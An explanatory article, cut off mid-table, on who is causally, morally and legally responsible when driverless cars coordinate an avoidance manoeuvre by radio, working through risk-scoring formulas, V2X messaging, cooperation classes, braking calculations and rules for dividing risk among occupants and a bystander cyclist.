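# Responsibility when driverless cars coordinate to avoid a crash

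## How driverless cars decide and how they exchange messages

A driverless car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software perform the whole driving task without a human watching the road. Together, that hardware and software form the automated driving system. Companies in the United States and China run such cars as taxis, or robotaxis. A driverless car can plan entirely alone: it observes the road, predicts what other road users will do and picks its own path. Radio makes another arrangement possible, in which two cars exchange messages and settle between them which one brakes and which one swerves. This is a coordinated manoeuvre, meaning an avoidance action in which at least one car's choice depends on what another car has told it or agreed with it. ("Agree" describes an exchange of data: one program proposes a plan, another confirms it, and both carry it out.)

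A problem arises when such a manoeuvre protects the people in both cars but hurts somebody else who had no part in the exchange. No human took part at that moment either, because software made the decision in a fraction of a second. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have all asked who is responsible in such cases, but they do not always mean the same thing by "responsible". Their answers also depend on technical details, particularly what each car could detect and how it compared possible paths.

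### From sensor data to a steering command

The automated driving system repeats a loop many times a second. It senses its surroundings, predicts how nearby objects will move, scores several paths the car could take (the candidate trajectories), and then steers, brakes or accelerates to follow the path with the best score. Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, uses cameras, radar, microphones and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), Waymo's public affairs manager, Claire Sands, said that when a child comes in front of the car, the system identifies the object as a child, projects the child's path and steers around it.

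Prediction is necessary because no car can stop at once. At 100 km/h, a passenger car needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer needs eight. Goodall (2014) concluded from this in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that driving at speed can never be completely safe. Nobody knows what every nearby driver or pedestrian will do in those seconds, so the system has to work with probabilities. It also cannot treat every possible collision as a real one. Some drivers approach a stopped queue at high speed and move into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until then, their path looks the same as the start of a rear-end crash, and a car that took evasive action every time would itself be dangerous.

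Scoring is the step that bears most on responsibility. A simple version of the calculation comes from Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

*X* is the set of outcomes that one candidate trajectory might lead to, and *x* is one outcome in that set. *s(x)* is the severity of that outcome, and *P(x | X)* is its probability if the car takes that trajectory. The system multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability, adds the products, and chooses the trajectory with the lowest total.

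Goodall's example is a two-lane bridge on which an oncoming bus veers into the car's lane. The car can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for the car alone. It can hit the bus head-on, which produces a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus corrects its course and otherwise ends in a severe crash for both. To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a severe crash scores 100, a moderate one scores 40, and the bus has a 90 per cent chance of failing to correct. Leaving the bridge then scores 100 and squeezing past scores 90, so the car chooses the head-on crash, which has the lowest score at 40. If the chance that the bus fails to correct were only 30 per cent, squeezing past would score 30 and the car would try that instead.

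The options also hurt different people. Leaving the bridge injures only the people in the car, while the head-on crash can also injure people on the bus. Applying the rule to get the lower total therefore moves some of the danger from one group to the other.

Goodall argued that cars distribute risk among people all the time in ordinary driving. A car that crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the risk of meeting oncoming traffic. Choosing a speed on a curve is the same kind of decision. The car, or its programmer in advance, has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how to divide it among the people affected. He also argued that ethical decisions arise wherever there is risk, and that driving always involves risk. This was his reply to critics who had objected that moral dilemmas on the road are too rare to deserve attention. He was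 writing in 2014, when no car could yet complete a whole trip without a driver, but his argument does not depend on the technology of the time.

A human driver in an emergency reacts under stress and with little forethought, while a driverless car applies logic that somebody wrote months or years earlier. Goodall called his formula primitive, and a current system does not have to contain it as a line of code. If a neural network has learned to prefer some paths to others, the training that people chose for it has set the trade-off.

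The formula adds up only the outcomes that the system treats as possible. If the sensors have missed a person and the system has no other evidence that the person is there, that person adds nothing to any total, however badly they might be hurt.

How much of the driving the software does varies from car to car. The standards body SAE International distinguishes six levels. At level 0 a human drives, perhaps with warnings or a moment of emergency braking. A level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a level 2 system controls both while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the system drives under set conditions, but a human must take over on request. A level 4 system needs no such human within its set area and conditions, and a level 5 system would drive anywhere. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel belong to level 4. (Goodall's papers use an older American scale that ended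 at 4.)

### What cars send to each other

Cameras, radar and lidar cannot detect objects hidden behind a lorry or a building. A car can learn of a hidden object, or of hard braking several cars ahead, through V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") messages, according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in their research survey, *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks*. V2X is the general name for radio messages between vehicles, and between vehicles and roadside equipment or networks. Shivam, in *V2X explained*, also includes alerts about pedestrians and cyclists, some of whom may carry connected devices. The equipment consists of on-board units in the cars and roadside units at junctions and along highways, according to Financial Express' *TRAI moves to enable connected mobility with V2X framework*, which describes plans by India's telecom regulator.

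Cars share most safety information through two kinds of message, regular status messages and emergency warnings. A status message gives the sender's position, speed, heading and braking state. In the United States, this is usually the basic safety message, which a car broadcasts about ten times a second. In Europe, it is the cooperative awareness message, which a car sends between one and ten times a second, more often when its motion changes quickly. A car sends an emergency warning in response to an event, such as hard braking or a breakdown. European cars send this warning as a separate message, while the American status message can include a flag that marks the event.

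Both are broadcasts, which any equipped car in range may pick up. No car has to reply, and the sender has no confirmation of which cars have received the message. That is enough for a warning, but to agree on a plan, each car needs confirmation that the other has received and accepted it.

Radio messages also get lost. No single loss rate is typical, because losses depend on distance, obstacles and how many other cars are transmitting. A car that travels at 50 km/h and sends a status message every tenth of a second moves about 1.4 metres between messages. If three messages in a row are lost, the receiver gets no update for four tenths of a second, while the car moves about 5.6 metres. If each message had an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost, three successive losses would occur only once in a thousand attempts. But losses are often not independent, because a lorry that blocks one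 message is likely to block the next.

A message that arrives can still be inaccurate or out of date. Zhang and colleagues list delay, poor synchronisation and position errors among the limits on shared data. Cars use satellite positioning to help place their observations on a common map, but tall buildings and tunnels block or distort the signal. An error of a metre may be harmless in a warning about a traffic jam, but not in a plan that sends a car onto a narrow shoulder. The messages normally carry a digital signature, which shows that they come from an enrolled device but not that the position they contain is correct.

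### Car A, car B and the cyclist

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case. Car A is a robotaxi made by M and run in a commercial fleet. Car B is made by N and privately owned. Both cars are driving themselves and are about to collide. They exchange messages and agree that A will brake and B will steer onto the shoulder. Both carry out the plan, and they avoid the collision without injury to any occupant. On the shoulder, B hits a cyclist whom neither car had detected, while A makes no contact with the cyclist.

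The cars have different makers, so two separately written programs produced the plan, and no single company designed, tested or can fully inspect both. Car A has a professional operator, whereas car B has an owner who bought it and may know very little about how it works. Neither car had detected the cyclist, so neither had a basis for giving the shoulder a worse score on the cyclist's account. The case does not establish whether better sensors would have found the cyclist in time, or whether a more cautious rule would have kept car B off a shoulder it could not fully see.

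To ask who is responsible for the injury is to ask at least three things, which everyday speech tends to run together:

- **Who caused it?** Causal responsibility is how far an agent's action made a difference to the outcome, with no judgement of blame. B struck the cyclist, but B was on the shoulder because of a plan that it had agreed with A. It is a factual matter, though not a simple one, what would have happened if A had sent a different message or none.
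- **Who is to blame?** Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an outcome. A falling branch can cause an injury, and nobody blames the branch. If blame is in place here, the candidates include people at M and N, the operator of A and the owner of B, and a good deal turns on what they knew and what they could control.
- **Who must pay?** Liability is a legal duty to compensate for an injury. Some legal rules impose it on a party that did nothing blameworthy. Punishment is a separate matter again, since a court can order compensation where nobody has committed an offence.

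The answers can differ. M might have contributed to the injury through A's message, deserve no blame for it, and still owe the cyclist money. Goodall drew a similar distinction in response to the claim that automated cars would rarely be responsible for a crash. He argued that being free of liability is not the same as behaving ethically, and that a car should also protect people who are themselves at fault.

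### Where things stand in late 2026

Cars like A are on the road in large numbers. Waymo operates in 15 markets and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Tesla carries passengers in Texas and Florida, and by November it had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles on the Texas register, according to Texas Public Radio.

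In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service covered 30 cities by October, according to the business site 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). The same article puts competitor Pony.ai's fleet at 2,768 robotaxis. Europe is at an earlier stage. Pony.ai began driverless test rides with invited passengers in Zagreb in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026). Waymo announced in August that it would map streets in Germany and test there with specialists at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

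Waymo has published a safety analysis of 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes involving cyclists than human drivers would have had. This is a fleet average, so it cannot show who is responsible when a particular cyclist is hurt.

In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, describes the two incidents behind the ban. In one, three driverless cars entered a construction zone. In the other, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, a signal that human drivers usually understand without a radio message.

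Cars like B are only now coming onto the American market. Many private cars already steer and brake themselves, but they are level 2 because their drivers must keep watching the road. In early December, Texas Public Radio reported that Tesla would begin selling its Cybercab, which it built for driverless use, to private owners in January.

V2X has spread more unevenly, mostly for warnings and traffic signals. The United States reserves a radio band at 5.895–5.925 GHz for it. Jalopnik's *The Technology That Promises To Make Smart Highways A Reality* lists projects in Indiana, Connecticut, Georgia, Utah and Ohio, and says the carmaker Stellantis uses V2X to detect emergency vehicles. In Cleveland, transport officials fitted buses with units that alert the driver to pedestrians at certain crossings, and drivers' reaction times fell by 19 per cent. One of the larger deployments covers 750 junctions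 around Phoenix, where Waymo also operates. Its supplier, OmniTrust (2026), says the first uses are signal priority for authorised vehicles and safety messages to drivers and road workers. None of these uses involves two cars coordinating an evasive manoeuvre.

Europe has relied largely on an older short-range radio related to Wi-Fi, although its spectrum rules also allow the newer cellular type, as Shivam notes. The two types cannot communicate directly, so cars from two makers may both carry V2X equipment and still be unable to exchange messages. Jalopnik lists China among the countries with smart highways, and a Korean trade-press article, *지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'…5G 승부수 삼아야* (정, 2026), describes the United States, China and Europe as building up their infrastructure step by step. Neither description shows how many Chinese cars can exchange messages.

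There is no confirmed case of a commercial fleet agreeing evasive manoeuvres with cars of another make. Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020) observed in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* that commercial cars could already change lanes by themselves, but without coordinating directly with the vehicles around them. Waymo's posts up to the end of October 2026 cover new cities, rider services and crash figures, and do not mention V2X or coordination with other makers' cars. This does not prove that no fleet coordinates in this way, because a company could do so without announcing it.

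## When an avoidance manoeuvre is a joint decision

Cars of different makes may not yet agree on evasive manoeuvres on public roads, but engineers have classified the forms such an agreement could take and have simulated several of them. The form matters for responsibility because it determines which vehicles or systems choose the manoeuvre. Mariani and colleagues define coordination as a decision-making process that arranges the actions of several vehicles towards a goal that none of them could reach, or reach as well, alone. They sort the methods by how much of the decision each vehicle makes itself. This scale is separate from the SAE levels of automation, so a level 4 robotaxi might choose its own path or follow one sent by a roadside computer.

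### Four classes of cooperation

SAE International's standard J3216 divides cooperative driving into four classes. In status-sharing, a vehicle reports where it is, how it is moving and what it has detected. In intent-sharing, it also reports what it plans to do. In agreement-seeking, particular vehicles exchange proposals and replies until they settle on a plan. In prescriptive cooperation, an authorised body such as a fleet operations centre or a roadside unit directs particular vehicles to act, and they comply. Car B could have ended up on the shoulder and hit the cyclist under any of these classes.

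| Class | What passes by radio | Whose program put B on the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | A and B broadcast position, speed and braking | B's, using A's data |
| Intent-sharing | A announces that it will brake in its lane | B's, treating A's plan as fixed |
| Agreement-seeking | A proposes that A brakes and B steers; B confirms | A's and B's together |
| Prescriptive | A roadside unit orders A to brake and B to steer | The roadside unit's |

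Under status-sharing, the cars exchange data, but neither commits to a manoeuvre. B's program uses A's reported speed to predict a collision and chooses to steer onto the shoulder, while A's program separately chooses to brake hard. The manoeuvre is still coordinated because B's choice depends on data from A. It would not have been coordinated if B had used only its own radar, even if B had taken the same path and hurt the same cyclist.

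With intent-sharing, the first car's announcement limits the second car's options. Once A announces that it will brake in its lane, B has to find a path around that plan. If B had first announced that it would brake in its own lane, A might have been the one to steer. The order of two messages sent a fraction of a second apart can therefore determine which car leaves the road, even though neither car sent the other a request.

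The running case belongs to the agreement-seeking class. B went onto the shoulder because one program proposed it and another accepted, so neither M nor N can say that the other company's software decided alone. But the two programs may not have contributed equally to the decision. If A's program offered only plans in which B left the road, it had already made part of the decision, because B could only accept the shoulder or refuse and risk the collision.

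Agreement also requires a common message format. SAE's standard J3186, published in 2023, defines a protocol in which one vehicle can request a manoeuvre and others can accept or refuse it. The European standards body ETSI has been working on a comparable Manoeuvre Coordination Service. These rules cover how vehicles exchange proposals, while each maker's software determines which proposal to make and how much danger to a bystander it may contain. Two cars could therefore follow the protocol perfectly and still send B onto a shoulder that neither car's sensors fully covered.

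### A roadside unit that gives orders

In the prescriptive class, a system outside both cars makes the decision. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built and simulated such a system in *COSAFE*. Each driverless car near a junction sends a roadside unit its position, speed, planned path and a processed picture of its surroundings. The unit combines these with its own sensor data and predicts how everybody will move over the next three seconds. It looks for collisions, missed stop signals, deadlocks in which cars wait for each other in a circle, and cars that stand still for no good reason.

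When a car's plan would lead to one of these hazards, the unit sends that car a replacement path. The other driverless cars carry on with their own plans. The unit cannot direct human drivers, cyclists or pedestrians, so it treats their predicted movements as fixed. It draws up candidate paths for each flagged car, then searches for the combination with the lowest total penalty in which no two paths conflict. If it finds nothing better, it orders all the flagged cars to brake.

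The simulations covered 46 routes with two to eight driverless cars on each, and each route was run with seven different driving systems. The roadside unit reduced safety violations by 88 per cent on average. In one variant, the unit picked the best path for each flagged car separately instead of choosing the paths jointly. With one of the driving systems, TCP, there were 21 collisions without a roadside unit, 82 with separate selection and 2 with joint selection. Separate selection led to more collisions because the paths that were best for each car individually conflicted with each other.

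The same holds for A and B. Braking and steering onto the shoulder were sensible only as a pair, so nobody can judge either action properly without looking at the other. For the same reason, a maker cannot defend its half of a plan simply by showing that its own car followed the lowest-scoring path.

The results come from a simulator and depend on good perception and timely messages. Wang and colleagues tested weaker radio links, again with TCP. Collisions rose from 2 to 6 when the unit's messages arrived half a second late, and to 3 when 30 per cent of them were lost. A car that received no order followed its own plan. This keeps the car moving sensibly, but it means one car can carry out its half of a joint plan while the other does something else. The unit also intervened unnecessarily. In about one in six interventions across the seven systems, the unprotected simulation showed no violation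 in the following three seconds.

In the running case, a camera on a pole might have detected the cyclist, which would have ruled out the shoulder. If the camera had also missed the cyclist, A and B would both have followed a third party's order, and whoever designs and runs the roadside unit could be blamed, along with M and N. CoSafe's scoring is also fairly simple. It favours routes that are far from other traffic and close to the car's original route, but does not estimate how badly a particular person would be hurt.

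### Three cars braking in a line

In a simpler situation with no steering, we can calculate what information one car needs about the others. *Ethical V2X* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2023) considers three driverless cars in one lane, numbered from front to back. When an obstacle appears, car 1 brakes as hard as it can, and car 3 does the same after a delay. Only car 2 can choose whether to brake at full force or more gently.

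| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 m/s | 18 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Hardest possible braking | 6 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Delay before braking | 0 s | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| Gap to the car ahead | – | 12 m | 10 m |

A car that travels at speed *v*, waits for a delay *τ* and then brakes at a steady rate *a* covers this distance before it stops:

$$s = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Car 1 has no delay and stops after 33.3 metres. Car 3 travels 49.3 metres in total, 16 before its brakes act and 33.3 while braking. Car 2 travels 9 metres during its delay and then 162/*a* metres while braking, where *a* is the braking rate still to be chosen.

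Car 2 starts 12 metres behind car 1. To avoid hitting it, car 2 must stop within 12 + 33.3 = 45.3 metres:

$$9 + \frac{162}{a} \le 45.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \ge 4.46\ \text{m/s}^2$$

Car 3 starts 10 metres behind car 2 and needs 49.3 metres, so car 2 must travel at least 39.3 metres before it stops:

$$9 + \frac{162}{a} \ge 39.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \le 5.34\ \text{m/s}^2$$

All three cars therefore stop without touching only if car 2, in the middle, brakes at 4.46 to 5.34 m/s². Braking at its full 7 m/s² is the instinctive response to an emergency and best protects car 2 from hitting the car in front. It also shortens car 2's stopping distance to 32.1 metres, so car 3 runs into it while both are still moving, with a speed difference of about 5.7 m/s (21 km/h).

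Even within the safe range, how hard car 2 brakes affects how the risk is divided between cars 1 and 3. At 4.5 m/s², car 2 stops 0.3 metres behind car 1 and 5.7 metres ahead of car 3. At 5.3 m/s², it has 5.8 metres in front and only 0.2 metres behind. Nobody is hurt in either case if every number is right, but a small error would put car 1 at risk at the lower braking rate and car 3 at risk at the higher one.

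Car 2 could measure the gaps and speeds with its own sensors, if it has any that face backwards, but it could not measure how hard car 3 can brake or how late car 3 will start. Sidorenko and colleagues propose that cars include their mass, type and braking limit in the less frequently updated part of their regular status messages, and their position and speed in the part that changes quickly. Car 1's warning would then include the time car 1 began to brake.

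The calculation is reliable only if that information is accurate. Suppose car 3 reports a braking limit of 6 m/s² but can manage only 5 because its tyres are worn. It then needs 56 metres to stop, which leaves car 2 with no safe braking rate. Car 2's program would choose a rate from a range that looked safe only because of car 3's incorrect report, and car 3 would hit car 2.

Sidorenko and colleagues conclude that vehicles must cooperate if they are to drive ethically, and their subtitle calls cooperation the "only ethical path" to safety among several vehicles. The example supports a narrower claim, that vehicles need to cooperate when they follow closely. A gap of 10 metres at 20 m/s is half a second of travel, much less than the two seconds that driving instructors commonly recommend. If car 3 had followed at about 17 metres, car 2 could have braked at full force without any messages from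 behind. Longer gaps remove much of the need for coordination, but fewer cars then fit on the road. Somebody who programs cars to follow closely, relying on radio to prevent crashes, has made a decision about risk well before any emergency.

### When some crash is certain

Sidorenko and colleagues then shorten the gaps to 5 metres between cars 1 and 2 and 7 metres between cars 2 and 3. By the same method, car 2 has to brake at 5.5 m/s² or more to avoid hitting car 1, but at no more than about 4.9 m/s² to avoid being hit by car 3. No braking rate satisfies both conditions, so at least one collision will happen whatever car 2 does.

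A program that has to compare collisions needs some way of scoring them. Sidorenko and colleagues use a harm function, a formula that scores how badly each vehicle comes off. For a collision between cars 1 and 2 it is:

$$H_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,\Delta v \qquad\qquad H_2 = \frac{m_1}{m_1+m_2}\,\Delta v$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, and Δ*v* is the difference in speed just before impact. The lighter car gets the higher score, because a collision changes its speed more. If car 3 hits car 2 with a speed difference of 5.7 m/s and both weigh the same, each scores about 2.9. If car 3 weighs twice as much as car 2, car 2 scores 3.8 and car 3 scores 1.9. The scores then go into a weighted total:

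$$H = W_1H_1 + W_2H_2 + W_3H_3$$

Each *W* is a priority weight that multiplies the harm to one party before the program adds up the harms. If all three weights are 1, the program minimises the total harm. If *W*₂ is 1 and the others are 0, it minimises the harm to car 2 without counting harm to its neighbours. Sidorenko and colleagues leave aside the ethics of setting these weights, which the next section discusses.

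The formula scores vehicles and has no separate term for the people inside or outside them, so a full bus and an empty van of the same mass would get the same score.

With the shorter gaps, car 2's braking rate decides who takes part in the crash:

| Car 2's braking | What happens | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.14 m/s² | Car 2 hits car 1 | Car 3 |
| 4.14 to 5.01 m/s² | Car 2 hits car 1, then car 3 hits car 2 | Nobody |
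| 5.01 to 6.62 m/s² | Car 3 hits car 2, then car 2 hits car 1 | Nobody |
| Above 6.62 m/s² | Car 3 hits car 2 | Car 1 |

The paper mistakenly advises braking at less than 6.62 m/s² to spare car 1. By its own account of the collisions, car 2 strikes car 1 at every braking rate up to 6.62 m/s². Car 1 escapes only if car 2 brakes harder than that, which is close to car 2's limit of 7 m/s². If a programmer used the paper's advice as a rule for protecting the leading car, car 2 would hit that car.

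The two middle bands exist because one collision leads to another. If car 2 brakes at 6 m/s², it would stop before reaching car 1 if the road behind were empty, but car 3 hits it and pushes it into car 1. At 4.5 m/s², car 2 hits car 1 first and loses speed so abruptly that car 3 hits it, though it would otherwise have stayed clear of car 3. The limits of 4.14 and 6.62 m/s² therefore depend on the cars' masses and how strongly they rebound, as well as on stopping distances. At 5.01 m/s², car 2 would hit car 1 at the same moment as car 3 hit car 2, about 2.9 seconds after car 1 began to brake. A tiny change in the braking rate from just below that value to just above it reverses the order of the collisions and changes the harm scores sharply.

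No braking rate saves car 2. Its program can spare the car in front, spare the car behind or involve both in the crash, and the people in those cars have no say in the decision. Their position resembles that of the cyclist in the running case, except that cars 1 and 3 supplied the data for the decision and appear in the calculation, while the cyclist did neither.

In this simplified model, the cars cannot steer, they brake at a constant rate, and each neighbouring pair can collide only once. Real crashes are more complicated, and a real program would have to decide without data on whether the road surface was equally good under all three cars.

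### When the warning comes late

The 2023 calculations treat the delays as known, but radio does not guarantee them. Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2024), in *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving*, therefore compared two ways of braking when warnings can get lost. Car 1 repeats its warning at regular intervals, and each repetition may be lost. In normal braking, cars 2 and 3 each brake at full force as soon as they receive the warning. In coordinated braking, which they call ethical braking, the cars have agreed in advance when each will start braking, and car 2 brakes more gently, at a rate chosen to reduce harm.

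The measure for each method was its expected harm, a probability-weighted total like the one in Goodall's formula. In one example, coordinated braking reduced expected harm from 2.66 under normal braking to 0.18, and raised the chance that no cars collided from about 15 per cent to 94 per cent. In another example, with more room between the cars, normal braking avoided any accident more than 80 per cent of the time, and suitably chosen gentler braking raised this to 100 per cent.

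In a third example, normal braking had a 1.8 per cent chance of avoiding every collision, while coordinated braking had none. But coordinated braking was far more likely to keep the crash mild, with total harm at or below 2 in 88.7 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent for normal braking. Sidorenko and colleagues consider it unreasonable to prefer normal braking for such a small chance. Most people would probably agree, but this is a judgement about which risks are acceptable, and the people in the cars might want to know that someone had made it for them.

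Coordinated braking works as planned only if both following cars receive the warning before their agreed starting times. It can fail in two one-sided ways:

- **Car 3 gets the warning late.** Car 2 has received it and brakes gently at the agreed moment, on the assumption that car 3 is braking too. Car 3 is in fact still travelling at full speed.
- **Car 2 gets the warning late.** It then brakes at full force. Car 3 received the warning in time, but it holds back until its agreed starting moment when it could have braked at once.

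In the first three-car example, if car 2 brakes at 5 m/s², car 3 stops about 2 metres behind it. Every extra tenth of a second before car 3 brakes shortens that gap by 2 metres. With warnings sent ten times a second, one more lost message would leave a gap of a few centimetres, and two more would cause a collision.

In a crash of this kind, neither following car has broken the agreement, because car 2 did what the plan required and car 3 acted as soon as it could. Any fault lies in the plan, which depended on a message whose arrival car 2 could not confirm. Investigators would need both cars' logs to establish which messages each car received and when. The figure of 0.18 already includes these failures, so coordination was still much better on average in that example, though that is little help to the occupants of a car that relied on another car that never got the message.

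Sending more confirmations does not entirely remove the problem. The car that sends the last confirmation cannot verify that it arrived, and if it waits for a reply, the other car is left in the same position. B may commit to the shoulder on the assumption that A has accepted the plan, while A is still waiting for B's answer. Designers have to choose what a car does when it cannot confirm an agreement, and for B the choice might be between braking in its lane and leaving the road.

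The cars also use up distance while they wait. In their 2023 paper, Sidorenko and colleagues estimated that car 2 would have to wait about 140 milliseconds and car 3 about 160 to keep the chance of a failed plan at 1 per cent, under one set of assumptions about the radio link. At 20 m/s, a car travels 3.2 metres in 160 milliseconds. In 2024 they proposed using coordination only where its expected harm is no higher than that of normal braking. This is a sensible minimum, but it applies to the group as a whole, so a plan could meet it and still leave one of the three cars worse off than it would have been without any agreement.

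### A program that learns how to brake

The earlier calculations assume that car 2 picks one braking rate and keeps to it. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) let the rate vary from moment to moment. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in simulation and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. The reward penalised collisions, dangerously small gaps and jerky control. Because a learned program can behave badly in unfamiliar situations, they added a check before car 2 acts. The system compares the harm from the best constant braking rate with the predicted harm from the learned plan, and uses the option with the lower harm.

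They tested the methods on 10,000 random cases, with gaps of 5 to 10 metres and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s.

| Method for car 2 | Cases with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant braking | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Learned braking with the check | 59.0% to 59.7% | 5.6 to 5.7 |

The harm scores here use the square of the speed difference, so they are not comparable with the 2.66 and 0.18 above. Learned braking avoided collisions in many cases where no constant braking rate could. The cases were deliberately severe, and more than half still ended in a collision. The simulated vehicles weighed between 4.5 and 5.9 tonnes, closer to a small lorry than to a family car.

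A separate test with a program that had not finished training shows why the check is useful. On its own, this program hit other cars less often than the best constant braking did, in 74.7 per cent of cases compared with 85.3 per cent. But it hit them harder, and its average harm was higher, at 12.2 compared with 9.9. A company that advertised only the collision rate could present the program as an improvement.

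Another result matters more for the question of who chose what. Wang and colleagues trained car 2 with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, using the same reward for both. In one scenario, the PPO version accelerated briefly before braking hard and kept more distance from the car behind. The SAC version slowed down through most of the episode and kept more distance from the car in front. Nobody had instructed either program to favour one neighbour. An engineer who picked an algorithm because it trained faster would also have unintentionally affected which neighbour got the larger margin.

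This complicates the comparison between human drivers and software. A written rule such as the weighted harm total at least shows which weights somebody set. A learned program's reward weights are also visible, but somebody has to run the program and measure the results to find out how those weights divide the danger.

### Whether silence is a choice

In the cases so far, every car has tried to pass on its information. *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when a car in the middle does not. A leading car brakes hard. The third car is out of the leading car's radio range and cannot see it because the second car is in the way. The second car can receive the warning and repeat it.

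Each condition had ten runs. When the second car repeated the warning, the third car braked 1.5 seconds after the leader and there were no collisions. When the second car had a radio but did not repeat the warning, the third car had to wait until it could see the danger. It braked 3.5 seconds after the leader, and 7 of the 10 runs ended in a rear-end collision. When the second car had no radio, the delay was 4.2 seconds and 9 runs ended in a collision.

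Ten runs are too few to say that a missing radio is worse than a silent one. The difference between no collisions and seven is much harder to attribute to chance, and the mechanism is fairly clear, since the repeated message gave the third car two extra seconds. Wu and colleagues caution that their simulated cars follow simplified rules and that the radio settings are typical values, not based on comprehensive measurements from real roads. The collision counts should not be read as rates for actual traffic.

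Whether the second car's failure to pass on the warning was someone's choice depends on why it happened. If the message was lost before it reached the car, nobody chose that outcome. If the car has a radio but its software discards other cars' warnings, someone at the manufacturer decided that it should, or decided not to write the function that would repeat them. They made that decision long before the emergency and without a particular driver in mind, but they had alternatives and could have predicted the likely effect on following cars. In this respect, the decision resembles the choice of priority weights in the harm function, which people also set in advance for strangers.

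A maker can have good reasons for keeping a car silent. If every car repeats every warning, the radio channel fills up and more messages get lost. A false or outdated warning, once repeated, could make a whole line of cars brake unnecessarily. A maker might therefore limit which warnings its cars repeat and how many times. Such a limit should be judged differently from a failure to consider the cars behind at all, although the third car's occupants would be in the same danger either way.

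A car with no radio is a harder case because the benefit of adding one depends on whether other cars have one too. Wu and colleagues also simulated two cars on crossing paths. When both had radios, the later car gave way in all ten runs, and the two never came closer than about 13 metres. When only one had a radio, the results were the same as when neither did, with a near miss at 5.6 metres on average and contact in 2 of 10 runs. A buyer who pays for a radio therefore gets nothing from it at that crossing unless the other car's owner has also bought one. If neither has, each owner can correctly say that their own radio would have made no difference, even though the crossing remains dangerous.

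It is also hard for other cars to detect that a vehicle is not sending messages. Wu and colleagues found that only 7 of 50 simulated communication faults caused a safety failure at the first attempt. Most lost or late messages did no harm, because a receiving car can tell that its information is out of date and drive more cautiously. It cannot tell that anything is missing when a vehicle it does not know about has never sent a message.

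Suppose that, in the running case, a delivery van parked near the shoulder had detected the cyclist and had a working radio, but its software did not share its sensor data. A and B would have exchanged the same messages and agreed the same plan. The van would have taken no part in their joint decision, and neither car's log would contain a message from it. Yet one broadcast from the van might have given the shoulder a worse score and kept B on the road.

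## Dividing risk among the people in and around the cars

If the parked van had shared its sensor data, cars A and B would have had a reason to include the cyclist in their calculation. They would also have needed a rule for weighing the danger to the cyclist against the danger to their own passengers. Engineers and philosophers have proposed several such rules, and not all of them would send B onto the shoulder.

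### Five rules and one shoulder

Suppose each car carries one person, and the van's message implies a 20 per cent chance that B will hit a cyclist on the shoulder. The cars can follow the original plan, or both can brake in their lanes and risk a low-speed collision. The numbers in the table are invented. Harm runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst injury), and risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm.

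| | A brakes, B takes the shoulder | Both brake in their lanes |
|---|---|---|
| A's passenger | 5% × 0.2 = 0.01 | 40% × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| B's passenger | 10% × 0.2 = 0.02 | 40% × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| Cyclist | 20% × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0 |
| Total | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Five rules give these results:

| Rule | Shoulder | Lanes | Plan selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | total risk 0.19 | 0.24 | Shoulder |
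| Equal risks | gaps between people 0.30 | 0.24 | Lanes |
| Protection of the worst-off | greatest harm 0.8 | 0.3 | Lanes |
| Own occupants first | A 0.01, B 0.02 | 0.12 each | Shoulder |
| Less protection for whoever created the danger (A) | total 0.185 | 0.18 | Lanes |
| The same rule (cyclist created the danger) | total 0.11 | 0.24 | Shoulder |

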